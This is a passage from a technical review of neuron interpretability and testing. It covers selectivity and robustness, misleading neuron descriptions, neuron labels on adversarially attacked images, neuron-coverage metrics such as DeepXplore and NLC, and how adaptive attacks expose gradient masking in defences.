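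Lowering selectivity made the networks more robust to ordinary corruption, such as noise and blur. In ResNet-18, α = −2 raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17%, with gains on all 15 types of corruption. Accuracy also rose on 14 of 15 types in ResNet-50 and 14 of 19 in ResNet-20. Raising selectivity either made no difference or lowered accuracy.

The effect reversed under FGSM and PGD attacks, where more selective networks kept more of their accuracy as the attack grew stronger. Adversarial training also raised selectivity, and stronger training attacks raised it more. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that neurons in less selective networks respond to small input changes more consistently from image to image, which an attacker can exploit. In the early layers of those networks, the activation changes caused by an attack also spread over more independent directions.

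The finding about attacks is less secure than the one about corruption. Leavitt and Morcos checked for gradient masking and concluded that it doesn't fully explain the result, so it may explain part of it. Their PGD attack also used steps of 0.0001 within a budget of 16/255, so on the usual pixel scale it would need over 600 steps to reach the edge of the budget. Selectivity made no difference on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to misclassify.

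### Whether robust networks are easier to interpret

The idea that robust networks are more interpretable owes much of its appeal to *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), by Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues. They used plain gradient ascent, without the usual tricks for suppressing noise, to synthesise images that strongly activated single neurons in adversarially trained networks. The images showed recognisable patterns, whereas the same procedure on ordinary networks gave what looked like noise. But *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) pointed out that the evidence that robust models were closer to human vision was still mostly pictures like these, and that the field needed extensive experiments with people.

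Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people could predict which images activate individual neurons in nine networks, including an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each neuron, crowd workers saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would score 50%. The experiment covered at least 84 randomly chosen neurons from each network, and 30 people judged each neuron.

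With photographs as examples, people scored about 80% on every network, and few differences between networks were significant. With synthesised examples, people scored significantly higher on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one, and higher than on every other network tested this way except GoogLeNet, a design from 2014. Photographs were still much more helpful than synthesised images. So adversarial training clearly improved the images that gradient ascent produces, as Engstrom and colleagues had found, but there is much less evidence that it made the neurons themselves easier to understand. The study included only one adversarially trained network.

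Scores on this task are hard to compare across networks. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated it after replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the activation ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the neuron. Chance was 50%, but people scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, because they could still rule out one of the two new images by its resemblance to the weakly activating examples. Relative to these baselines, ResNet-50's original 83% is a gain of 23 points and ViT-B/32's 80% is a gain of about 26, which reverses their order. Without a baseline for the robust ResNet-50, we can't tell how much of its advantage is real.

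Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the crowd workers with a program that uses a model of perceived image similarity to choose between the two new images. The program's scores for single neurons had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores. To test its predictions, they had it pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested neurons in each of two networks, and people then did much better on the easy ones. Across more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks, more accurate classifiers had less interpretable neurons. Robust networks tend to be less accurate on clean images, so if their neurons are easier to interpret, their lower accuracy might be part of the reason.

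Automatic measures don't all agree. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores neurons on how clear and how mixed their example images are, and reports that smaller, less accurate convolutional networks usually score lower.

Reznik and colleagues found a mismatch between robust classifiers and human judgement, which gives another reason for doubt, although it concerns final categories rather than neurons. When they accounted for the confidence of both the classifiers and the people, they found a weak positive match for the two convolutional networks but not for the two transformers.

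The evidence linking robustness to interpretability is weaker still outside images. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), other kinds of data don't show the same match between robust features and patterns people recognise, and adversarial training can make explanations less faithful. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that adversarially trained toy networks represent fewer features, with less overlap, but leaves open whether this makes real networks easier to interpret.

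### How descriptions go wrong

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and car fronts, often because the network represents more features than it has neurons and stores them in superposition. A viewer who sees only the few images that activate such a neuron most strongly may notice one trigger and miss the others.

A description that fits a neuron's top images may apply to few others. Zimmermann and colleagues made their task harder by drawing the strongly activating test image from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top. Scores dropped sharply for both networks tested, and fell almost to chance with synthesised examples. Activations tapered off smoothly, so the most extreme images did not form a separate cluster with its own meaning. People had learned what the neuron's few strongest images looked like, but not how to predict its activation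 in general.

A neuron's description can also depend on which inputs the researcher searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched several text datasets for the sentences that most activated a BERT neuron. The top sentences from one dataset often shared an obvious theme, but the theme differed between datasets. Each dataset covers only part of the range of sentences that BERT can represent. For example, a neuron whose activation rises with musical content and, separately, with dates would look like a music neuron in a dataset of concert reviews and a date neuron in a dataset of historical summaries. Each label is partly right but would mislead someone who used it on the other dataset.

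Synthesised images don't depend on a dataset, but they have a deeper problem. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered networks so that feature visualisation produced whatever pictures they chose, while the networks behaved almost exactly as before on natural images. One of their methods adds a small circuit that distinguishes natural images from synthesised ones. In effect, the neuron's output becomes

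a(x) = n(x) · a_original(x) + (1 − n(x)) · a_decoy(x)

where n(x) is 1 for a natural image and 0 for an image in the course of synthesis. Gradient ascent starts from noise, so it climbs a_decoy and never reveals what the neuron does with photographs. Someone would have to build such a circuit on purpose. But Geirhos and colleagues also found that in an ordinary network, synthesised and natural images of the same class produce quite different activations through many of the layers, so the pictures may mislead even when nobody has tampered with the network.

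*VITAL* (2025) synthesises images whose internal activations resemble those of real photographs. In a 58-person study, participants found these images much easier to understand than those of MACO, an earlier method, but their ratings can't show whether a neuron responds to real photographs in the same way.

People can also be confident in a wrong description. Colin and colleagues asked participants to describe features of six vision transformers in their own words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. They used CLIP to measure how well each description fitted the image regions that most activated the feature, and another model to measure how closely different people's descriptions agreed. Features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, had the highest average confidence, 3.68, but ranked last for agreement and second-to-last for fit. The features came from sparse autoencoders, networks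 that rewrite activations as a larger set of features, each meant to have one meaning. Confident mistakes therefore occur even after an attempt to separate the meanings mixed together in single neurons.

The CLIP score compares a description with only the nine images that most activate a feature, so a description could score well and still fail on other images. Colin and colleagues also used a task that is stricter in this respect, in which participants saw a new image and clicked where they expected the feature to be active. A similar test of written descriptions would ask someone to predict a neuron's activation from the description alone, using images that cover the neuron's whole range of activations and include attacked images.

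### Labels on attacked images

Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, compared what neurons respond to in clean and attacked images. They attacked each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set ten times, each time targeting a different one of the ten classes the networks rated least likely. For each neuron, they looked at the 1% of clean images and the 1% of attacked images that activated it most.

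In VGG-16, the clean images that most strongly activated neuron 147 showed bird heads. The attacked images that most strongly activated it showed many kinds of objects, most of which the network misclassified as birds. Attacked photographs of real birds did not activate it strongly.

To measure this across neurons, Dong and colleagues described each neuron by three lists of class shares: p for the true classes of its top clean images, q for the true classes of its top attacked images, and t for the classes that the attacks on those images aimed at. They compared p with q, and p with t, using cosine similarity adjusted so that related classes, such as two breeds of dog, count as partly alike. Here is a made-up neuron, with cats and dogs treated as wholly unrelated:

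| | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| p: top clean images | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| q: top attacked images, true class | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| t: top attacked images, target class | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The similarity of p and q is (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9)/(0.825 × 0.906) = 0.35, and that of p and t is 0.99. This neuron's activation follows the attacker's target, not the animal in the picture. In the real networks, neurons with clearer labels, meaning those whose top clean images came from more closely related classes, had lower similarity to the true content of attacked images and higher similarity to the target.

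Dong and colleagues conclude that such neurons do not truly detect objects. But part of the pattern follows from how attacks work, because an attack that aims at "bird" will tend to raise the activation of any late neuron that adds to the "bird" score. The result shows that such a neuron can be active when the image contains no bird, but the neuron may still be part of the network's internal signal for "bird".

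In a shorter paper with the same title, Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019) ran Network Dissection on clean and attacked images. The table gives the share of neurons that matched a texture, an object, or any of Broden's six kinds of concept.

| Network | Texture, clean | Texture, attacked | Object, clean | Object, attacked | Any, clean | Any, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, standard | 11.9% | 2.9% | 34.6% | 6.4% | 62.4% | 13.0% |
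| VGG-16, adversarially trained | 18.0% | 14.1% | 30.9% | 17.4% | 64.6% | 40.3% |
| ResNet-18, standard | 12.7% | 4.3% | 33.8% | 6.1% | 57.5% | 12.2% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 21.3% | 15.0% | 33.8% | 6.8% | 69.8% | 26.7% |

In both standard networks, about four in five matches disappeared under attack. Adversarial training preserved many more, but in ResNet-18 most of the additional matches it preserved were for textures, and object matches fell almost as much as in the standard network. It also increased texture matches, but not object matches, on clean images.

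These networks are a poor guide to strongly robust ones. Even after training with FGSM, they classified only about a quarter of images correctly under a single FGSM step of one brightness level, when the usual ImageNet budget is four levels. Dong and colleagues also added a loss term that penalised differences between the features of clean and attacked images, so training directly targeted some of the greater consistency.

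*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) reports a similar effect in a primate's visual cortex, where small image changes, with an L2 length of 2.5, could completely alter which categories activated the recorded neurons. Neuroscientists have long classified such neurons by the categories they respond to most strongly.

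### A "dog" neuron and an attacked cat

Suppose a neuron labelled "dog" has an average activation of 6 on clean dogs, 0.5 on clean cats, and 5 on cats that an attack has made the classifier call dogs. The label may be wrong, and the neuron might instead respond to a fine texture that is common in dog fur and that the attack added to the cats. Or the label may be right about the neuron's role in the network, and the attack may have induced the network's representation of a dog by changing many earlier activations. The activation would be 5 in either case, so it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

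Linear probes for other dog-related concepts can help test whether a "dog" neuron's description survives an attack. In *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*, Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019) did something similar with whole feature vectors. They learned a linear map from a ResNet-152's features on clean images to attributes such as "red belly", then attacked only the classifier and applied the map to the features of the attacked images. When the classifier mistook a painted bunting for a herring gull, the predicted attributes changed from a red belly and blue head to a white belly and white head. A separate object detector, which the attack didn't target, could still locate attributes shared by the two classes but not those belonging only to the wrong class. After adversarial training, when the network classified an attacked image correctly, the predicted attributes matched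 the true class.

This suggests that attacks induce a broad representation of the wrong class, but the attribute labels allow another explanation. Gulshad and colleagues labelled the training data with one list of attributes per class, so the map could have learned to recognise "herring gull" and produce the associated list without detecting white bellies.

A better test of the "dog" neuron would use probes for muzzles, floppy ears and fur texture, trained on labels for individual images so that the concepts vary within each class. The probes' inputs would exclude the neuron, because its activation could otherwise drive their outputs. If the probes for muzzles and ears respond to the attacked cats as they do to clean dogs, the attack has induced much of the dog representation, and "dog" is a fair description of what the neuron signals to later layers. If only the texture probe responds, the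 label is probably too broad. Clean photographs of the same texture without a dog would confirm this if they also activate the neuron.

Probes can also be wrong, because the attacked activations may be unlike any in their training data. Probes for irrelevant concepts, such as wheels, provide a check. If they also respond to the attacked cat images, the muzzle probe's response is weak evidence that the activations encode a muzzle. Adding random noise of the same size as the attack would show whether any small disturbance has the same effect.

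None of these measurements shows whether the neuron helped cause the error. To find out, one could run the restoration test on this neuron alone, rather than on whole layers as Labiosa and colleagues did, and measure how far the score for "dog" falls.

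## Neuron coverage as a measure of how well a classifier has been tested

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that a set of test inputs activates above a threshold. It is meant to measure how much of the network the tests have reached, because a neuron that stays inactive on every test image may still cause errors on other images. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the measure by analogy with code coverage, which programmers use to judge software tests.

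### From lines of code to neurons

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines that run at least once during testing. Suppose one branch runs only when the input is a particular number. Tests that never use that number can't reveal a bug in the branch, but a coverage report will show that the branch hasn't run. Low coverage means that some of the code is unchecked, but full coverage doesn't prove that the program is correct, because a line can work for one value and fail for another.

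Counting lines is no use for a neural network, which runs the same code on every input. Ten random inputs were enough for 100% code coverage of each of the 15 networks that Pei and colleagues tested. They therefore count neurons instead. For a test set T and a threshold t,

coverage = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) / (total number of neurons)

where out(n, x) is the neuron's activation on input x, commonly averaged over the grid if the neuron is a convolutional channel. Here is the calculation for four neurons and three inputs:

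| Neuron | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Covered at t = 0 | Covered at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | yes | yes |
| B | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | yes | no |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| Coverage | | | | 75% | 50% |

The threshold can also change which input looks like the better test. At t = 0, input 2 on its own covers three neurons and input 1 covers two, but at t = 0.5, input 2 covers none and input 1 covers one.

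The formula in the DeepXplore paper requires a neuron to exceed the threshold on every input, which must be a mistake. Under that formula, only neuron C would count at t = 0, and adding a test could never raise coverage. The paper's prose describes the version above, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gives the correct formula.

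With any threshold above zero, coverage depends on the scale of the activations, a problem it shares with activation sensitivity. If we double neuron B's activations and halve its outgoing weights, its largest activation becomes 0.8, and coverage at t = 0.5 rises from 50% to 75% although no prediction has changed. A threshold of zero avoids this for neurons that follow a ReLU, but it is often too easy to pass.

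Pei and colleagues rescaled each layer's activations when a network's layers had different output ranges, so that the least active neuron in a layer scored 0 and the most active scored 1. A threshold of 0.75 then selects neurons whose activation is close to the highest in their layer. The researchers applied this threshold to three small digit classifiers. The full MNIST test set of 10,000 images covered 57.7% of the neurons in LeNet-1 (30 of 52), 76.4% in LeNet-4 and 83.6% in LeNet-5.

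The other 22 may still have contributed to predictions on the test set, because a neuron can respond to many images and affect many predictions without its activation ever coming near the highest in its layer. All three networks were more than 98% accurate on the test images, so low coverage does not mean that a network works badly.

### Searching for disagreements

DeepXplore is also the name of the program that Pei and colleagues built to generate new tests. It needs at least two networks trained for the same task. If they disagree about an input, at least one of them is presumably wrong, so nobody has to label the new inputs by hand. The program

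- starts from an input that all the networks assign to the same class c, and picks one network j at random;
- picks a neuron n that no test has activated yet;
- changes the input by gradient ascent to raise the objective below, within rules such as "only brighten or darken the whole image";
- stops when network j disagrees with the others, and adds the new input to the test set.

The objective is

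Σ_{k≠j} P_k(c) − λ₁ · P_j(c) + λ₂ · out(n, x)

where P_k(c) is the probability that network k gives to class c. The sum keeps the other networks on their original answer, the λ₁ term pushes network j away from it, and the λ₂ term raises the activation of the unused neuron. In one case, a network trained to steer a car turned left on a photograph of a road, correctly, but turned right into the guardrail on a slightly darker version.

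The search started from 2,000 images and found at least 1,969 disagreements for each of three ImageNet classifiers. These inputs are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the search does not limit the size of the perturbation and can change the brightness by a large amount. The search also misses any error that all the classifiers share.

### Finer criteria

A simple threshold records only whether a neuron has been active, so an activation of 0.6 counts the same as one of 60. In 2018 Ma and colleagues published DeepGauge, a set of finer criteria. Most of them first record the lowest and highest activation of each neuron on the training data. Yang and colleagues give the formulas, which amount to the following:

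| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Divide each neuron's training range into k equal sections. The score is the share of all sections that some test reaches. |
| Boundary coverage | Each neuron has two regions outside its range, one below and one above. The score is the share of these regions that some test reaches. |
| Strong activation coverage | The share of neurons that some test pushes above their training maximum. |
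| Top-k coverage | The share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. |
| Top-k patterns | The number of different combinations of top-k neurons, taken over all layers, that the tests produce. |

Suppose a neuron's activation ranged from 0 to 10 in training and is 1, 3, 3.5 and 12 on four tests. With k = 5, each section is two units wide and the tests reach two of the five, so the neuron's k-multisection coverage is 40%. The activation of 12 is above the training maximum, so the neuron has 100% strong activation coverage and 50% boundary coverage. If the neuron uses a ReLU, its boundary coverage can't exceed 50%, because its activation can't fall below the training minimum of 0.

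A set of ordinary photographs can score high on k-multisection coverage, but only inputs unlike the training data score high on boundary and strong activation coverage. A report of "high coverage" is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester names the criterion.

With text classifiers, the number of values to cover is also a problem. In *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022) count every coordinate of every token's vector, not just the CLS vector, and every attention weight, which sets how much one token's vector draws on another's. For BERT and texts of up to 128 tokens, that makes about 1.3 million coordinates (128 × 768 × 13, counting the embeddings as a layer) and 2.4 million attention weights (128 × 128 for each of 12 heads in 12 layers).

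Mask Neuron Coverage divides each of these values into sections, as k-multisection coverage does, but counts only the sections reached by words and word pairs that matter to the classifier. To find them, Sekhon and colleagues insert an extra layer after the word embeddings and train it while leaving the classifier's own weights alone. The training rewards the layer for dropping word pairs and penalises it for altering the classifier's predictions. The score is

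(W + λA) / (W_total + λA_total)

where W is the number of sections that the tests reach in the vectors of important words, A is the same for attention between important pairs, and λ sets the balance between them. The totals count all the sections.

### Neural Coverage and the order of the tests

Several of these criteria depend on a setting such as t or k, and those that count single neurons treat them as independent. In 2023 Yuan, Pang and Wang proposed eight requirements for a good criterion, including that it use continuous activations without thresholds, account for correlations between neurons, and have no settings to choose. They also proposed an alternative criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), which by their analysis was the only one to meet all eight.

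For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its activation over the tests. For a layer of m neurons it is

NLC_layer = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

where the covariance cov(i, j) is positive if neurons i and j tend to rise and fall together, negative if one rises as the other falls, and equal to the variance when i = j. The network's score is the sum over its layers.

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, January 2026) argues that NLC isn't a coverage criterion, mainly because it is not monotonic. A criterion is monotonic if adding tests can never lower the score. This seems essential, since a new test can't undo what earlier tests have checked. Suppose a neuron has activations of +10 and −10 on two tests, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 100. If we add two tests with activations of +5 and −5, the variance falls to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4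 = 62.5, so the larger test set gets a lower score.

Yuan and colleagues had anticipated this and proposed ignoring any test that would lower the score. But the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the ±10 pair comes first, the score is 100 and the ±5 pair is ignored. If the ±5 pair comes first, the score is 25, and adding the ±10 pair raises it to 62.5. A threshold criterion avoids both problems because a neuron counts as covered once any test has activated it, regardless of the other tests or their order.

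To test how much the order of inputs affects the score, Kim and colleagues shuffled the test sets 20 times for each of three networks on two datasets. The lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. These differences are modest, but they could easily reverse the ranking of two similar test sets.

They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every network, so the score mostly reflects that layer, although it is meant to describe the whole network. This is probably because variance depends heavily on scale. NLC also has no upper limit, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

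Kim and colleagues suggest that a better summary of each layer would be the determinant of the covariance matrix, which reflects the volume that the activations occupy. They acknowledge that it would not fix the main problems. Another drawback is that a single neuron with a constant activation makes the determinant zero, however much the other neurons vary.

Researchers have claimed that neuron coverage reveals untested behaviour, helps testers find more errors, and measures robustness. The evidence for these three claims differs a good deal.

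### Coverage and untested behaviour

There is good evidence that more varied tests produce higher coverage. Pei and colleagues compared pairs of MNIST images in LeNet-5, where each image activated about 84 of the 268 neurons. Pairs showing the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, compared with 45.9 for pairs showing different digits. A test set that left out a digit would therefore probably fail to activate some neurons.

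In *Antidote or Placebo?* (October 2026), Ren, Song and colleagues reported the broadest study so far of coverage in language models, including BERT, T5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. They compared 5,000 varied texts with an equally large set made by repeatedly making slight changes to a small sample of those texts. They also made a larger set of altered copies, whose coverage should fall between the other two. For BERT, neuron coverage at t = 0.75 was 83.0% for the varied texts, 74.6% for the larger set of copies and 65.7% for the smaller one. The expected order held in 26 of 33 combinations of model and criterion on classification tasks. Most of the exceptions involved NLC or thresholds so low that nearly every neuron was covered. At t = 0.25, BERT's coverage was 100% for all three sets.

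Coverage also rose with the number of classes. In BERT it was 59.0% for 2,500 texts of one class, 67.5% for 5,000 texts of that class, and 83.0% for 5,000 texts from two classes. This expected order held in 30 of 33 combinations. Part of this result is automatic, because adding texts to a set can't lower its score on any monotonic criterion. Nearly all the two-class scores match those for the full balanced test set to three decimal places, so the comparison may really be between one class and all of them.

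Kim and colleagues had already objected to this way of testing a criterion, which Ren and colleagues took from the NLC paper. It assumes that altered copies of a few inputs are less varied than a full test set, but the activations they produce may be just as varied. Kim and colleagues grouped the CIFAR-10 test images into 100 clusters by their activations, took one image from each cluster, and filled out the set with noisy copies. The resulting activations were distributed almost exactly like those of all 10,000 images. Copies of 100 images from a single cluster matched much less closely. So a well-chosen small sample can be fairly representative, and a criterion that scores it highly isn't necessarily wrong.

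A more basic limitation is that most criteria count neurons one at a time. Pei and colleagues motivate neuron coverage with a network that has one neuron for "nose" and another for "red". The network might call a clown a car because of the red nose, and ordinary tests would rarely include a clown. But photographs of a face and a red car would cover both neurons without testing the combination that fails. Top-k patterns do count combinations, but there are too many for any test set to try them all.

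Low coverage can therefore be a sign of a missing class or a repetitive test set, provided the threshold isn't so low that every neuron exceeds it, but high coverage is weak evidence that the tests are thorough.

### Coverage and errors

The evidence that neuron coverage helps find errors is mixed and depends largely on what coverage is compared with. Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on MNIST three times with the coverage term and three times without it. Including the term raised coverage by just over one percentage point but reduced the number of disagreements found each time, from 871 to 776, from 789 to 680 and from 734 to 658.

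They argue that the disagreements were more diverse, because the average distance between a new image and its starting image rose in all three runs, from 237.9 to 283.3 in the first. But distance from the starting image doesn't show that the new images differ from one another. In this experiment the program could only brighten or darken whole images, so a larger distance just means a larger change in brightness.

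In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues tested neuron coverage on PGD, a standard attack, in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* According to Yang and colleagues, the study added a term to PGD that rewards higher neuron coverage, which made the attack worse at producing adversarial examples. Kim and colleagues report that the higher-coverage inputs could look less natural, and that coverage sometimes correlated negatively with finding faults. One explanation is that the gradient of the loss already points towards an error, so adding any other goal turns the search away from it.

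Yang and colleagues compared the gradient attacks PGD and FGSM with DeepHunter, a program that applies random changes such as blurring, rotation and noise and uses coverage to guide its search. The gradient attacks caused misclassifications significantly more often than DeepHunter did (p < 0.001). This repeated a result that Yan and colleagues published in 2020 and extended it to a larger network and to satellite images.

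However, DeepHunter did find errors that the gradient attacks missed. After adversarial training with gradient attacks, classifiers did worse on DeepHunter's images (p = 0.024). The training also didn't help with errors from a version of DeepHunter limited to changes in brightness, contrast and pixel values, so rotation and blurring, which gradient attacks can't produce, can't fully explain this. These results support testing with more than one kind of change, but they don't show that DeepHunter needed coverage to find the errors, because its random changes might have been enough.

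For text, Sekhon and colleagues used coverage to remove redundant tests. CheckList, a tool for testing language models, fills templates to produce many similar sentences, such as "I liked the cabin crew" and "I liked this aircraft". The researchers checked each sentence in turn and discarded it if it didn't raise coverage. Across 23 kinds of test for sentiment classifiers, this cut the test sets by an average of 64% for BERT and 63% for RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with improved training. They report that the filtered sets retained failing tests and that the failure rate rose by an average of 13.78 percentage points for BERT and 7.29 for RoBERTa.

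Those gains come from the best of ten coverage thresholds for each kind of test. Averaged over the thresholds, the failure rate rose by 1.55 points for BERT and fell by 1.85 for RoBERTa. Discarding tests at random would leave the failure rate unchanged on average, so the filter did little better than chance. The paper doesn't include a random comparison for this experiment. The mask also made little difference, since coverage without it cut the test sets by the same 63% and changed the average failure rates by +1.10 and −1.10 points.

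A filter described as "retaining failing tests" can still discard many of them. Suppose 150 of 1,500 tests fail, a rate of 10%, and a filter removes 64% of the tests, leaving 540. If 11.55% of those fail, the filter has kept about 62 failing tests and discarded about 88. Many of the 88 may repeat the same fault, in which case losing them does no harm, but we can't tell from the failure rate whether the filter also discarded the only example of some other fault.

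In another experiment, Sekhon and colleagues compared coverage with random selection as ways to choose extra training sentences for BERT. Accuracy on sentiment classification was 90.41% with coverage and 90.45% with random selection. Accuracy on recognising duplicate questions was 91.03% with coverage and 90.96% with random selection.

Ren and colleagues measured whether inputs that cause errors add more coverage than inputs that don't. They started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly and added either 5,000 adversarial versions or 5,000 versions with harmless noise. In BERT and similar models, neuron coverage at t = 0.75 rose by 2.6 points with the adversarial texts and 2.4 with the noise. Strong activation coverage rose by 20.1 and 19.4 points. Across all models and criteria, the adversarial texts added only about 0.3 points more on average. Many of the differences were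 statistically significant, so the effect is probably real, but it is far too small for a tester to use coverage to judge whether new inputs have exposed errors. The adversarial texts may also have contained more changes, which could explain the difference.

Guiding a search by coverage worked somewhat better. Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 altered texts from 1,000 originals by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. They counted how many changed the classifier's answer:

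| Guidance | Texts that changed the answer |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The gain from neuron coverage alone is 15 texts in 10,000, which could easily be due to chance. Using all three criteria found 29% more than random changes did, but took about four and a half minutes more computation.

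But the guided search can also alter the same text repeatedly. When an altered text raises coverage without changing the answer, the program puts it back in the queue and alters it again. The random search, as Ren and colleagues describe it, alters only the original texts. The guided texts can therefore build up more changes, which makes a different answer more likely whether or not coverage is a useful guide. Putting texts from the random search back in the queue equally often would separate the effect of coverage from that of the extra changes. Some of the altered texts may also have changed in meaning, as Hauser and colleagues found for synonym attacks, in which case the new answer could be right.

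Testing guided by neuron coverage may work better than changing inputs blindly, but there is no good evidence that it works better than an attack that uses the gradient of the loss.

### Coverage and robustness

There is little reason to expect neuron coverage to measure robustness, because coverage depends on the tests as well as the classifier. Adding test inputs can raise a classifier's coverage without changing its robustness. Coverage could still be linked to robustness indirectly, if robust networks tended to have higher coverage on the same tests, or if retraining on high-coverage tests made a network more robust.

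Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), a different group from the one that ran Network Dissection on attacked images, looked for both links in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10, with designs ranging from LeNet-1 to ResNet-101. They attacked each network with FGSM, with Carlini–Wagner, and with JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels by a large amount. They then retrained each network three times, adding the adversarial examples from a different attack each time, which gave 75 more networks. For all 100 networks, they computed 25 measures, including eight coverage criteria. The work took more than 6,100 hours of GPU time.

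They compared the measures using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Neuron coverage correlated negatively with the CLEVER score, one of their measures of robustness, with values between −0.16 and −0.29. At −0.29, the network with higher coverage has the lower robustness score in about 65% of pairs. Neuron coverage did not correlate significantly with their other measure, the Lipschitz constant. The only positive correlation between any coverage criterion and robustness was a weak one between strong activation coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10.

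Both robustness measures are proxies. The Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how much the outputs can change for a given change in the input. Dong and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the limits for each layer, and the result can be far larger than any change that occurs. It also depends on scale. Multiplying the final layer's weights and biases by 10 makes every logit and the Lipschitz constant ten times as large, but every prediction stays the same, under attack or not.

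The CLEVER score is more relevant to robustness because it estimates how much an image must change before the prediction can change. But it is calculated from a sample of gradients, so it can be too high if the sample misses regions where the network's output changes steeply. Dong and colleagues also reduced the number of images to 50 for GoogLeNet because the calculation was so slow. Robust accuracy under a strong attack would have been a more direct measure.

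The comparison also doesn't test what most supporters of coverage claim, because Dong and colleagues ran the same test set through every network on a given dataset. Differences in coverage therefore reflect the networks rather than the thoroughness of testing. A negative correlation could arise if robust networks have fewer active neurons.

The retraining experiment tests the claim more directly. For each retrained network, Dong and colleagues compared how much the new adversarial examples had raised coverage with how much retraining had changed robustness. They found no significant positive correlation for any criterion, and top-k coverage correlated negatively with the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10. They suggest that the analogy with software fails here because a programmer can fix a bug without changing the rest of the program, whereas retraining can change the whole network in ways that are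 hard to predict. The results also varied between network designs, and the GoogLeNets often showed the opposite pattern to the others.

Yang and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. They applied random changes to training images and kept only the altered images that the classifier misclassified. They retrained one set of classifiers on the images that raised coverage and another on those that didn't, so the two sets of images differed mainly in coverage. Eleven measures of quality, including the misclassification rate under attack, showed no significant difference between the two sets of classifiers, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. P-values above 0.05 don't rule out a small benefit from higher coverage.

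## Detectors and defences built on neuron measurements

If certain neurons cause adversarial errors, monitoring them should reveal an attack, and stabilising their activations should make the classifier more robust. A defence built on a neuron measurement therefore also tests that measurement. But the result depends heavily on the attack used, because many defences that seem strong fail against attacks designed specifically to defeat them.

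### Adaptive attacks and gradient masking

A fair test needs an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, because a defence can hide the gradients that PGD follows without removing any adversarial examples. With this gradient masking, PGD fails and the classifier looks robust, but a different attack can still fool it.

For example, the two-pixel classifier's margin for "cat" over "dog" is x₁ − 2x₂, which is 0.1 for the image (0.9, 0.4). If a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth before classification, a tiny change to a pixel has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves. An adaptive attacker can compute the gradient as if there were no rounding, which gives a step with signs (−1, +1). With ε = 0.06, the image becomes (0.84, 0.46). The defence rounds this to (0.8, 0.5), where the margin is −0.2, so the classifier outputs "dog".

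Very large logits can also reduce the gradient to zero. If the correct class leads by 110, softmax gives the other class a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes zero. An attacker can avoid this by using a loss computed directly from the logits. If a defence adds random noise, a single gradient is unreliable, so attackers average the gradient over many random draws.

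A common sign of gradient masking is that a weaker attack beats a stronger one. An attack with full access to a network should do at least as well as a black-box attack or one prepared on a different network. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* gives an example in its tests of CAAA, an earlier defence that shifts each input in the direction opposite to an attack. CAAA raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 52.5% to 75.5% under AutoAttack. But the defended network scored only 60.1% under a black-box attack called RayS, and 52.5% on images that the attacker had prepared on the undefended network, so the apparent gain of 23 points was entirely due to the choice of attack.

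### Detecting attacks on face recognition

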